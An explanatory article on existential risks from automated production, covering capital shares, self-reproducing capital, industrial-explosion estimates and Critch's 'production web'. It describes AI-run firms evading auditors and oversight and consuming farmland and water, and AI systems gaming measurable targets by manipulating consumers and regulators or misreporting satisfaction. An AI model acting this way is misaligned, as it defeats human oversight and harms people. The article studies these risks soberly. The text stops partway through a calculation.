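# Existential risks from highly automated property and production systems

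## What automated property is and how it could threaten humanity

Highly automated property and production systems are factories, data centres, robots and companies run by artificial intelligence (AI). These systems, together with the rules about who owns and controls them, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Writing on these risks draws on economics, law and AI safety. Most of it consists of arguments and models about economies that do not exist yet, with measured facts, such as the share of income that goes to wages today, used mainly as starting points.

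In an automated factory that makes water pumps, for example, robots do the machining, assembly and packing, while software orders the steel, schedules the work and sets the prices. Shareholders own the company, a few managers run it, and the country where the factory is located taxes and regulates it.

### Capital, labour and full automation

Capital is everything productive other than human labour. At the pump factory, it includes the building, the robots, the chips and the scheduling software. The company's money is not capital in this sense, though it can buy capital. Once the company has paid its suppliers, the remaining income from the pumps goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of the capital. Across a whole economy, these fractions are called the labour share and the capital share. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts the capital share in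 the developed world at between 20 and 40 percent historically, and notes a recent rise to as much as 44 percent in American business outside farming.

Full automation is a state in which machines can do every task that production needs, all the way up the supply chain. A pump company with no workers in its factory falls short of this if it still depends on miners, lorry drivers, power-station engineers and lawyers. For Trammell, full automation requires that every good or service, or a close substitute for it, be technically possible to automate, and that capital be abundant. People might still work in such an economy, perhaps for very high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. If the machines could also build and maintain more machines without human labour, they would be self-reproducing capital, which could grow much faster than any economy limited by its supply of workers.

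The effect of more robots on the labour share depends on whether capital and labour are gross complements or gross substitutes. Trammell explains the difference with hammers and hands. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less for its owner, and the workers who swing them earn more. If earnings per hammer fall faster than the number of hammers grows, the owners' share of total income shrinks, and capital and labour are gross complements. If hammers could swing themselves, each new one would add almost as much as the last, the owners' share would grow, and capital and labour would be gross substitutes.

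The test in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Piketty and the inequality puzzle* is whether a 1 percent increase in capital, with nothing else changing, lowers the return on a unit of capital relative to the wage by more or less than 1 percent. To illustrate with a larger change, suppose capital earns 30 of every 100 units of income, labour earns 70, and the capital stock doubles while the workforce stays the same. Capital's share of income drops to about 22 percent if its relative return falls by two thirds, but rises to about 39 percent if that return falls by only a quarter.

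The historical evidence mostly suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued the opposite in 2013, and Trammell thinks he was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. Once robots and computers can do everything, extra robots stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income approaches 100 percent.

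That last step is a prediction, and it depends heavily on everything being automated. If some important goods still need people, Trammell expects demand for labour to soar, and the labour share could even rise. Workers might therefore do very well in an economy that has automated nearly all tasks, then lose most of their share of income when the last ones are automated.

### Owning the factory and controlling it

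Ownership is a legally recognised claim on an asset and its income. Control is the practical power to decide what the asset does. In a one-person workshop the same person has both, but at the pump factory they are divided among several parties.

| | What they hold | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The profits, a vote on the directors, the right to sell their shares | Courts that cannot enforce the vote; a company too complicated for them to judge |
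| Managers | The choice of products, suppliers and software | Reliance on software whose decisions they cannot check |
| Software | No legal claim, but direct command of purchasing, prices and machines | Managers who can switch it off or replace it |
| Host state | The power to tax, inspect, fine or close the company, and to enforce everyone else's property rights | A company that can move abroad, or that the country cannot do without |

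In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) described several of these powers. He observed that companies can dismiss their workers, but owners stay until they sell, so dividends continue even under total automation. Voters write the tax laws. A court can fine or dissolve a company with no humans inside it, and legislators can require limits on conduct in the company's own software. Moravec thought these instruments would grow stronger along with the machines. His essay also contains reasons to doubt this. Communities that tax too heavily drive companies away, and companies competing for customers build ever better models of human psychology and use them to steer those customers, who are also the voters expected to keep the companies in check.

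Ownership may matter most for ordinary questions about jobs and pay. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* calls it the prime determinant of how robots affect most workers, and recommends that workers own part of the capital that replaces them. But a share in an automated company is worth something only as long as somebody can make the company pay its shareholders, so control matters at least as much as legal title for the survival of humanity.

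### When a social harm becomes an existential one

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses a similar definition from Toby Ord and contrasts it with a broader one from Nick Bostrom, which covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. The difference matters here because a thriving civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but might not be under Bostrom's if its future counted as desirable.

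Inequality, unemployment and recession do not meet this standard by themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and lists mass unemployment from automation as an example. If the pump factory dismisses its staff, a town suffers, and if every factory does the same, whole countries may become poor and unstable. But the people survive, and they can still tax the factories, change the government or rewrite the law. If they fail, later generations can try again.

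Such a harm becomes existential only if people also lose the means of survival or permanently lose the power to change the arrangement, which is known as lock-in. People lose the means of survival when they can no longer buy, grow or seize the food, water, land and energy they need. For example, if a country gets all its water from automated companies, high water bills are a social problem. The problem would become existential if the same thing happened worldwide and no shareholder, voter or minister could make the companies deliver water or ever regain the power to do so.

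Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because no observation made today can show that an arrangement will last forever. Great fortunes tended to break up through wars and spendthrift heirs. Trammell argues that these shocks could disappear if AI locks in a more stable world, or lets people control their wealth more fully after they die. This argument is a reason to take lock-in seriously, but it doesn't show how likely lock-in is.

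The harm could also build up gradually. Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh objects that smaller disruptions can accumulate and weaken economies and political institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Much of the worry about automated production concerns this kind of slow change. In some versions there is no final shock, and people hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back.

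Writers on the subject call a loss of power relative if people stay well off, and absolute if they can no longer secure basic needs. Absolute disempowerment of all humanity would clearly be an existential catastrophe if it lasted, but people disagree about the relative kind, in which humanity could live comfortably and decide nothing. Moravec looked forward to a long and comfortable retirement for the human race, paid for by robot industry. Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI as existential. Readers who care mainly about welfare may disagree with them, but anyone who thinks steering its own future is a large part of humanity's prospects will agree.

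### Early versions of the worry

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were building their own successors as masters of the Earth. He expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and make new ones. He also saw that this protection might not last, because machines would depend on people only until their own "reproductive organs" developed, and it was in people's interest to develop them. The letter is partly a joke and ends with a call to destroy every machine, but many later arguments also depend on whether machines can reproduce without human labour.

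Moravec applied the idea to companies in a 1993 essay. He described the first fully automated companies evolving out of existing firms near cities, then moving to cheaper sites that are too hot, dry or poisonous for people. He was hopeful about the outcome, provided that voters protected their benefits and law-abiding companies suppressed outlaw ones. Charles Platt, who interviewed him for *Wired* in 1995, objected that a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first set looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, according to a database of predictions at Elon University. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws that governed them. In the same interview, according to the database, he imagined a bankrupt company leaving its research division unsupervised in space, where the machines carry on as "self-sustaining, superintelligent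 wildlife".

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, added the question of who would command the machines in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). His passage on elites quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski considered what would follow if machines did all work. People might come to depend so completely on the machines' decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a tiny elite might keep control of the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. It could then kill the rest of humanity, let it dwindle through lower birth rates, or keep people like domestic animals. Bostrom later described an outcome in which even the elite is gone, leaving a society of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody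 there to benefit". Slate Star Codex Abridged explains that this could happen because much of what people value, perhaps including consciousness itself, may not be the most productive use of resources.

### Routes to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause into deliberate misuse, misalignment, and unintended systemic effects. Alignment is how closely an AI system, a firm or an economy follows the wishes of the people it is meant to serve; a misaligned AI system pursues something else. Self-reproducing capital could speed up any of the threats described below.

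Two routes need a hostile actor or a misaligned AI system:

- A small group of owners or officials uses automated industry and automated force to seize the state, and then no longer needs anyone's cooperation to keep it.
- AI systems with goals of their own acquire companies, land and machines, perhaps by entirely legal means, and use them against human interests.

The others need neither, although hostility or misalignment would make each of them worse:

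- Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose out to faster ones that do not, until a "production web" of automated companies trades within itself and nobody can steer it.
- Governments and firms stop needing people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so lose their reasons to look after them, a process known as gradual disempowerment.
- Returns on capital compound for a few owners until everyone else depends permanently on their goodwill.
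- Automated industry expands until it takes the land, energy or tolerable climate that people need to live.
- People forget how to feed and supply themselves without the machines, and then the machines fail.

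## How machines could produce more machines without human labour

A stock of machines can reproduce itself even if no single machine can build its own copy, as long as its mines, power stations, chip plants, robot factories and construction equipment can supply, repair and replace one another. Trammell notes that this could be true even if the supply chain behind each part were so long that no factory replicated itself on its own site. But if any step in the chain still needs human labour, the whole stock depends on people.

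### Where production still depends on people

Suppose the pump company orders another robot. Miners dig the ore, power stations supply the electricity, suppliers make the chips, motors and gears, and a factory assembles the robot. Builders put up the hall where it will work, technicians keep it running, and engineers design it and write its software. In 2026, people still do part of the work at every step.

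AI has advanced furthest in design. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to prove open problems in mathematics. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, nevertheless thinks these systems are not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He has tried to automate his own job, without success.

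Automation of physical work is further behind. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked vision and reasoning, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI is starting to remove that limit, and Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes two remaining obstacles. Robots need large amounts of training data about the physical world, which shared datasets only partly supply, and behaviour learned in simulation often fails in the real world.

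*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
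| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The growth in humanoid robots is weak evidence of automation, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms do far more of today's factory work, and their production is growing slowly.

Robot factories also employ people. RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid plant, makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000 and a planned staff of 500. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 output, would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. That is a small workforce by world standards, so a shortage of assembly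 workers would probably not stop the first wave of robots. But production would still depend on human labour, and these figures leave out the people who make the parts.

### The arithmetic of growth

Economists describe production with a formula that turns amounts of capital and labour into an amount of output. A common version is

Y = K^0.35 × L^0.65

where Y is output per year, K is capital and L is labour. If capital doubles while labour stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 2^0.35, or about 27 percent. Four times the capital produces only about 1.6 times the output. Four times as many machines also wear out four times as much, so the cost of replacing them eventually uses up everything the economy saves. Growth then stops unless technology improves or the workforce expands.

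If machines can do all the work, labour drops out and the formula becomes

Y = A × K

where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output. If people save and reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d.

If A = 0.5, s = 0.6 and d = 0.1, machines worth 100 produce output worth 50 a year, of which 30 goes into new machines. Wear destroys 10, so the stock grows by 20, or 20 percent a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in about 3.5 years. If A is 1 instead, the stock grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

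Growth also depends on the saving rate. With A at 0.5 and wear at 0.1, an automated economy that saves only a fifth of its output has a growth rate of 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0. The United States saves roughly a fifth today. Binder puts consumption at about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. He expects saving to rise after automation because extra factories would no longer stand idle for lack of workers. This prediction is plausible, but it depends on what owners and governments choose to do.

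The two formulas also differ in how inventions affect growth. When labour is scarce, an invention raises output, but growth then returns to its old rate. When capital reproduces itself, an invention raises A, which makes growth permanently faster. Trammell points out that the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries despite many inventions, so capital has probably not been self-reproducing so far. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. If machines also took over research, they could both multiply and improve themselves, and A would keep rising.

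### Why hardware becomes the scarce factor

The formula Y = A × K treats all capital alike, although anyone can copy software at almost no cost and every robot takes metal, energy and time to build. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore split production into two levels. On the lower level, human thinking (H) and AI software (AI) combine into total cognitive work, S:

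S = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

On the upper level, cognitive work combines with hardware, K, which here means machinery and buildings as well as robots and computers:

Y = (α × K^θ + (1 − α) × S^θ)^(1/θ)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponents θ and ω determine how easily one input can replace the other. A negative exponent makes two inputs gross complements, so the scarce one holds back output, and a positive exponent of up to 1 makes them gross substitutes. Growiec and colleagues keep θ negative throughout, because a machine needs instructions and instructions without a machine produce nothing. The value of ω depends on how capable AI becomes, which gives them three cases:

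- **AI remains a tool.** Here ω is negative. Software piles up, human thinking becomes scarce, and the share of income paid for AI eventually falls towards zero.
- **AI takes over some essential tasks.** People move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and earn high wages. Output rises much further than in the tool case, but the shares of income end up in the same place.
- **AI takes over every essential task.** Here ω is positive, and production can continue without human thinking. Hardware becomes the only scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100 percent.

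In the last case the income share of AI software also falls towards zero, even though software does all the cognitive work. An example with α = 0.5 and θ = −1 shows why. With one unit of hardware and one unit of cognitive work, output is 1 and hardware earns half of it. Ten units of cognitive work raise output to 1.82 and hardware's share to 91 percent. With a hundred units, output is 1.98 and hardware's share is 99 percent. More cognitive work cannot raise output above 2, because one unit of hardware can carry out only so many instructions. Near this limit, output grows only if hardware does, and the two-level function becomes Y = A × K with A = 2.

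This result requires cognitive work to keep growing faster than hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that assumption would leave hardware's share below 100 percent. Either way, hardware's growth rate would determine the whole economy's growth rate.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, finds that economic growth can accelerate even if people keep some jobs. He calls work a bottleneck if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, with energy, logistics and food as likely examples. Work such as live performance or fine dining is accessory, because the economy can grow without more of it. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, even if only people ever do accessory work such as waiting at tables. Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing, but does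 not explain who or what builds the chips and power stations.

### The industrial explosion

The research organisation Forethought has studied how fast the hardware itself could multiply. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote about such an "industrial explosion" in 2025, and in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI plans the work, and people carry it out with their hands. This could start before there are many capable robots, but the number of people limits how far it can go.
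2. **Autonomous replicators.** Robots and automated factories do the physical work, including the work of making more robots and factories. This is self-reproducing capital.
3. **Atomically precise manufacturing.** Machines build products with control over the position of each atom, far beyond what any factory can do now.

Binder lists several estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's, that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times of a week. To double weekly, capital would have to grow at a rate of about 36 a year, so even with no consumption and no wear, each machine would have to produce 36 times its own value annually, compared with the values of 0.5 and 1 used in the worked example above. A power system that takes a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it could not double in a week either. Weekly doubling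 therefore depends on technology that nobody has built, while yearly doubling might be possible with factories similar to today's.

Binder tested the yearly figure with input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers its electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a few percent. Binder took the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and added data on the equipment each industry holds and how fast that equipment wears out.

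He then replaced every worker with machines. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. In his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that one AI server, at $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The computing power needed to match a brain is very uncertain, with plausible estimates spanning a factor of 10,000.

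The last step was to find the mix of industries that could expand fastest if all output went back into production, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann had solved. That mix is mostly construction, machinery and metals, with few consumer goods. With equipment running at emergency levels, the economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in under eleven months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories keep today's hours, doubling takes just over two years. If people instead consume half of the output, doubling takes 20 months.

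These rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Binder expects the shift to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

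The calculation deliberately leaves out new technology. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that this makes it too cautious, because today's factories use extra materials and machinery to save labour, and would be designed differently if labour were nearly free. But the tables cannot show whether robots will ever do all the work that people do now. Binder accepts that slow growth remains possible if full automation never happens.

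### What could slow it down

Binder argues that production can grow substantially even while machines cannot do some tasks. If people must still do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. He expects machines to have learned the missing task by then, after a little over four doublings. The argument is stronger for tasks many people could learn, such as inspecting finished pumps, than for specialist work on chip-making equipment, where training twenty times as many people would take years. If the missing task is never automated, the economy ends up in the middle case described by Growiec and colleagues.

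A single component can cause the same problem. High-precision reducers are gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand for robots suddenly jumps.

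Chips may be a harder case. A commenter on Binder's series objected that advanced chip-making is very complex and has long lead times, so more spending might not be enough to expand it quickly. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build extra capacity to make up for delays. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by counting chip-making as part of a larger industry. The objection still stands, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production.

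Wartime industry roughly shows how fast manufacturers can respond to demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation began. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. Denain and Rivière use cases like these, along with the supply of factories and parts, to estimate how many humanoid robots manufacturers could make if demand exploded at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates assume that people still run the factories, so production could be higher if robots build more robots after the first few waves.

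Construction time accounts for part of the delay. Building a new car or robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West. Binder counts about half of the construction time as lost, because materials arrive gradually and the last ones are added just before the factory opens. Even with realistic delays, he finds that the automated economy doubles in well under two years. Permits could make the delays much longer.

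Raw materials would slow growth only slightly, since mining makes up about 1 percent of output in Binder's tables. He estimates that as the best deposits run out, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. This would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An automated economy could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead. Binder expects that, at today's costs, such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

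Depreciation matters most when machines are unproductive. In the worked example, doubling wear from 0.1 to 0.2 would lengthen the doubling time from 3.5 years to about 7. Binder's estimate already includes normal wear, but official figures don't account for how hard machines are used. If wear rose with use, his estimated growth rate at emergency levels would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, a small change for an economy growing at nearly 80 percent a year.

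Governments could also refuse to allow such growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the growth but doubts that it could stop it. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, a neighbour could build them and take the profits, and that a country that held back would fall behind its rivals in industry and military strength. No data comparable to the input-output tables supports this political claim. Anyone ignoring a ban would still need chips, gearboxes and machine tools, and as long as only a few countries make these, those countries could enforce limits on everyone else.

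### Measuring whether capital is reproducing itself

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, by Trammell and his colleagues Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy, proposes a measure that could show whether the whole supply chain still needs people. Robot sales and AI test scores cannot show this. The measure, called the network-adjusted private capital share, is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to capital instead of labour, counting every stage of the supply chain.

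Suppose the pump company sells a pump for $100. It pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital, and spends $50 on steel and parts. If the suppliers buy nothing from anyone else and split their $50 equally between workers and owners, capital receives $30 plus $25, or $55 in total, and the adjusted share is 55 percent. Replacing everyone at the pump factory with robots would raise the share, but it could not reach 100 percent while the suppliers still paid wages. At 100 percent, machines would produce the pump without any paid human work.

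The lab tracks this share for electronics manufacturing and also records the highest share in any industry. Both figures measure what has already happened, so they would give little warning of a sudden change. They could also stay below 100 percent because a few indispensable specialists were paid very high salaries, even if machines did nearly everything else.

As of July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. The share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below a peak reached earlier this century. Output and productivity were growing at close to normal rates, and electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual.

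The ordinary capital share, which covers the whole economy rather than one product's supply chain, did count as strong evidence of transformation under the lab's rules. Those rules compare recent values with a range centred on the 2010 level, so a rise that began long before modern AI can qualify by continuing. The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher profit margins. The electronics figures are more relevant to self-reproducing capital, because every robot and data centre needs chips and circuits. Those figures showed no sign that the people who make electronics were becoming less necessary.

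## How competition could remove people from economic decisions

Several writers argue that competition would force owners to hand important business decisions to machines, because a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Automating all the work in an economy would not by itself have this effect, since owners could run factories without workers and still decide what to make.

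### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version of the argument in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay that he labelled as speculation. He imagined a company that makes electric car batteries. The company exists to make a profit, but its inventor may also believe in the technology, and its workers may want to support their families.

The Slate Star Codex essay then replaces these people one at a time. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, replaces the inventor. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each replacement raises profits, so shareholders have a reason to approve it, but it also removes somebody who wanted the company to do more than make money. Alexander called the end point an "ascended economy", in which economic activity no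 longer has any connection to human control.

### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch turned this idea into a detailed story. The main version in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* has six steps:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that hold back start to lose ground.
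2. The most automated firms answer faster and handle more deals at once. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a production web that needs no input from other companies.
3. The software learns to improve itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace the staff at most of these firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages.
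4. Waiting for banks wastes time, so the firms pay one another in digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that the firms harm consumers.
5. Company directors can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms threaten human survival, their sites are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
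6. The firms no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until people cannot survive.

Nobody in the story wants this outcome. Customers want cheap goods, managers want less work, and directors want to keep up with their rivals.

The second step is the reason firms would stop dealing with people. Grey and Segerie give the example of an automated steelmaker that asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore. Most have sales teams who need hours or days to check stock and prepare a quote, while a few have software that replies in seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from the automated suppliers.

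The example is plausible for goods whose prices change by the minute, but less so for ore that spends weeks on a ship, because a quote that arrives a day sooner barely changes the delivery date. Automated suppliers might still win such orders by charging less, since they have no sales team to pay, but human suppliers could then compete on quality or reliability.

Critch also wrote a much faster version, in which the firms are decentralised autonomous organisations, which are software that holds money and makes contracts without a human manager. They begin building their own mines and factories within six months. In the second year, some of them build factories that make more factories. Each of these takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. This is far faster than Binder's estimate of about a year for an automated economy to double, but Critch took no position on how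 fast such a web could really grow.

### Why the order of events might not matter

The slow story comes in three versions, which differ in who automates what.

| Version | What companies automate first | How the firms escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' decisions | They abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work, with management software later | They abandon banks for digital currencies |
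| Banks adapt | Managers' decisions | Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper |

All three end in extinction. Critch uses them to explain what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process continues even if something disturbs one participant. "Agent-agnostic" means it does not much matter which participant does which job. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can also lead at different times.

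In the production web, competition keeps automation going. If the pump company slows down to let people review its decisions, customers move to a faster rival, and the economy automates as quickly as before. Shutting down one company or repairing one AI system therefore achieves little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure on everybody and building AI systems that care about human survival. He adds that persuading a whole group to change course can be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

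The three versions illustrate that the same pressure could produce the same result by different routes. They do not prove that the process is robust, because one person wrote them all and chose the endings. Only evidence about real companies could show whether they would respond to the pressure so reliably. One reviewer of Critch's post called some of its assumptions unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against firms that automate.

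Governments have also stopped competitive processes before. Grey and Segerie give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. The scientific evidence was clear, industry had substitutes to sell, and poorer countries received money and technology. An agreement on automated companies would be harder to reach, because AI changes faster and the profits from breaking the agreement could be larger.

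### Pursuing what is easy to measure

People could also stay formally in charge but lose control through the targets they set. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to lead a team at OpenAI, described this in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

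Machine learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a score. A company can measure profit, sales or customer ratings every day, but it is much harder to measure whether customers are better off over their lifetimes. As the systems improve, they find ways to raise the score that have less and less to do with what people wanted. Christiano expected companies to profit increasingly by manipulating consumers and influencing regulators. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would merely convince them that they had succeeded.

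The pump company's directors might tell the software to raise customer satisfaction. It could make better pumps, or it could send the satisfaction survey only to customers whose pumps still work. Scores would rise either way, so the directors couldn't tell from the scores which it had done. They would lose control despite continuing to check, because they were checking the wrong number, whereas the people in Critch's story lose control because they stop checking.

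*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether this is likely enough to worry about, though its author considered none of the objections decisive. The argument depends on a large gap between machines and human institutions. People already chase bad targets, but they often notice and change them. The danger is greater only if AI makes measurable goals much easier to reach but leaves other goals almost as hard as before. AI could also help people notice that a target has gone wrong, for example by interviewing thousands of customers about their pumps.

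### Would a company stop serving its shareholders?

Christiano joined a long discussion of the production web in the comments under Critch's post. He and Critch agreed that competition pushes companies to automate and reinvest, but they disagreed about why that would harm anyone.

Christiano objects by considering a company whose AI systems pursue what its shareholders want. Such a company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as possible, so competition would not drive it out of business. But it would produce to benefit its shareholders, and it could give them the proceeds whenever they asked. If food or water ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Shareholders could starve only if the systems running their companies knew of a better course and did not take it. On this view, the production web is a scenario about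 misaligned AI, and competition matters mainly because it gives people a reason to use AI systems they should not trust.

Critch answered with a story about a board of directors and an automated chief executive. At first the directors meet with it regularly and correct decisions they dislike. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the system to act without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway, so it is following its instructions throughout. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because competition law limits agreements between rivals.

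Suppose two pump companies each choose whether to keep the meetings. The figures are invented and represent what each company is eventually worth to its own shareholders, taking into account any harm from unsupervised decisions.

| | Company B keeps meetings | Company B drops meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps meetings | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 12 |
| Company A drops meetings | A gets 12, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

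Each company gains 2 by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 7 instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Critch calls it a failure of bargaining. If a regulator fined each company 3 for dropping the meetings, both would keep them.

Christiano did not accept that the automated chief executive in this story is aligned. He considered a system that keeps someone happy with each decision while drifting further from what that person wants to be a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. In his view, an aligned system would explain the danger to the board. Another commenter asked why it wouldn't also propose a joint arrangement to the other boards, since their systems would all have reached the same conclusion. One possible obstacle is that an aligned system is not automatically good at negotiating with other companies,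 a point Critch had made earlier and Christiano had accepted.

A company can also raise its share price while harming its shareholders. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a company that poisons the place where its shareholders live. Today's companies already have this problem, and an AI system that faithfully maximised the share price would make it worse. Christiano's argument holds only if the system pursues all of the shareholders' interests.

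*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a chief executive who can consult AI instead of her directors. Because AI can give strategic advice and assess projects, it may make her less reliant on the board's expertise and change what information the directors receive. Boards could therefore lose influence even without pressure from faster rivals. However, the chief executive in the model is human, and the directors can still dismiss her.

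The law, by contrast, gives directors a reason to keep overseeing decisions. In the US state of Delaware, where many large companies are registered, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company and respond to warning signs. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies this duty to AI systems that can change how they improve themselves. Shareholders could sue a board that told its automated chief executive to stop reporting. However, shareholders rarely win such cases, and directors could probably satisfy a court by receiving regular reports, even if they did not fully understand them.

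### How small errors could add up

Part of the disagreement was about the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round "almost aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1.

The effect is already large after 10,000 decisions. If each decision keeps 0.9999 of the alignment that was there before, the amount left is

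0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

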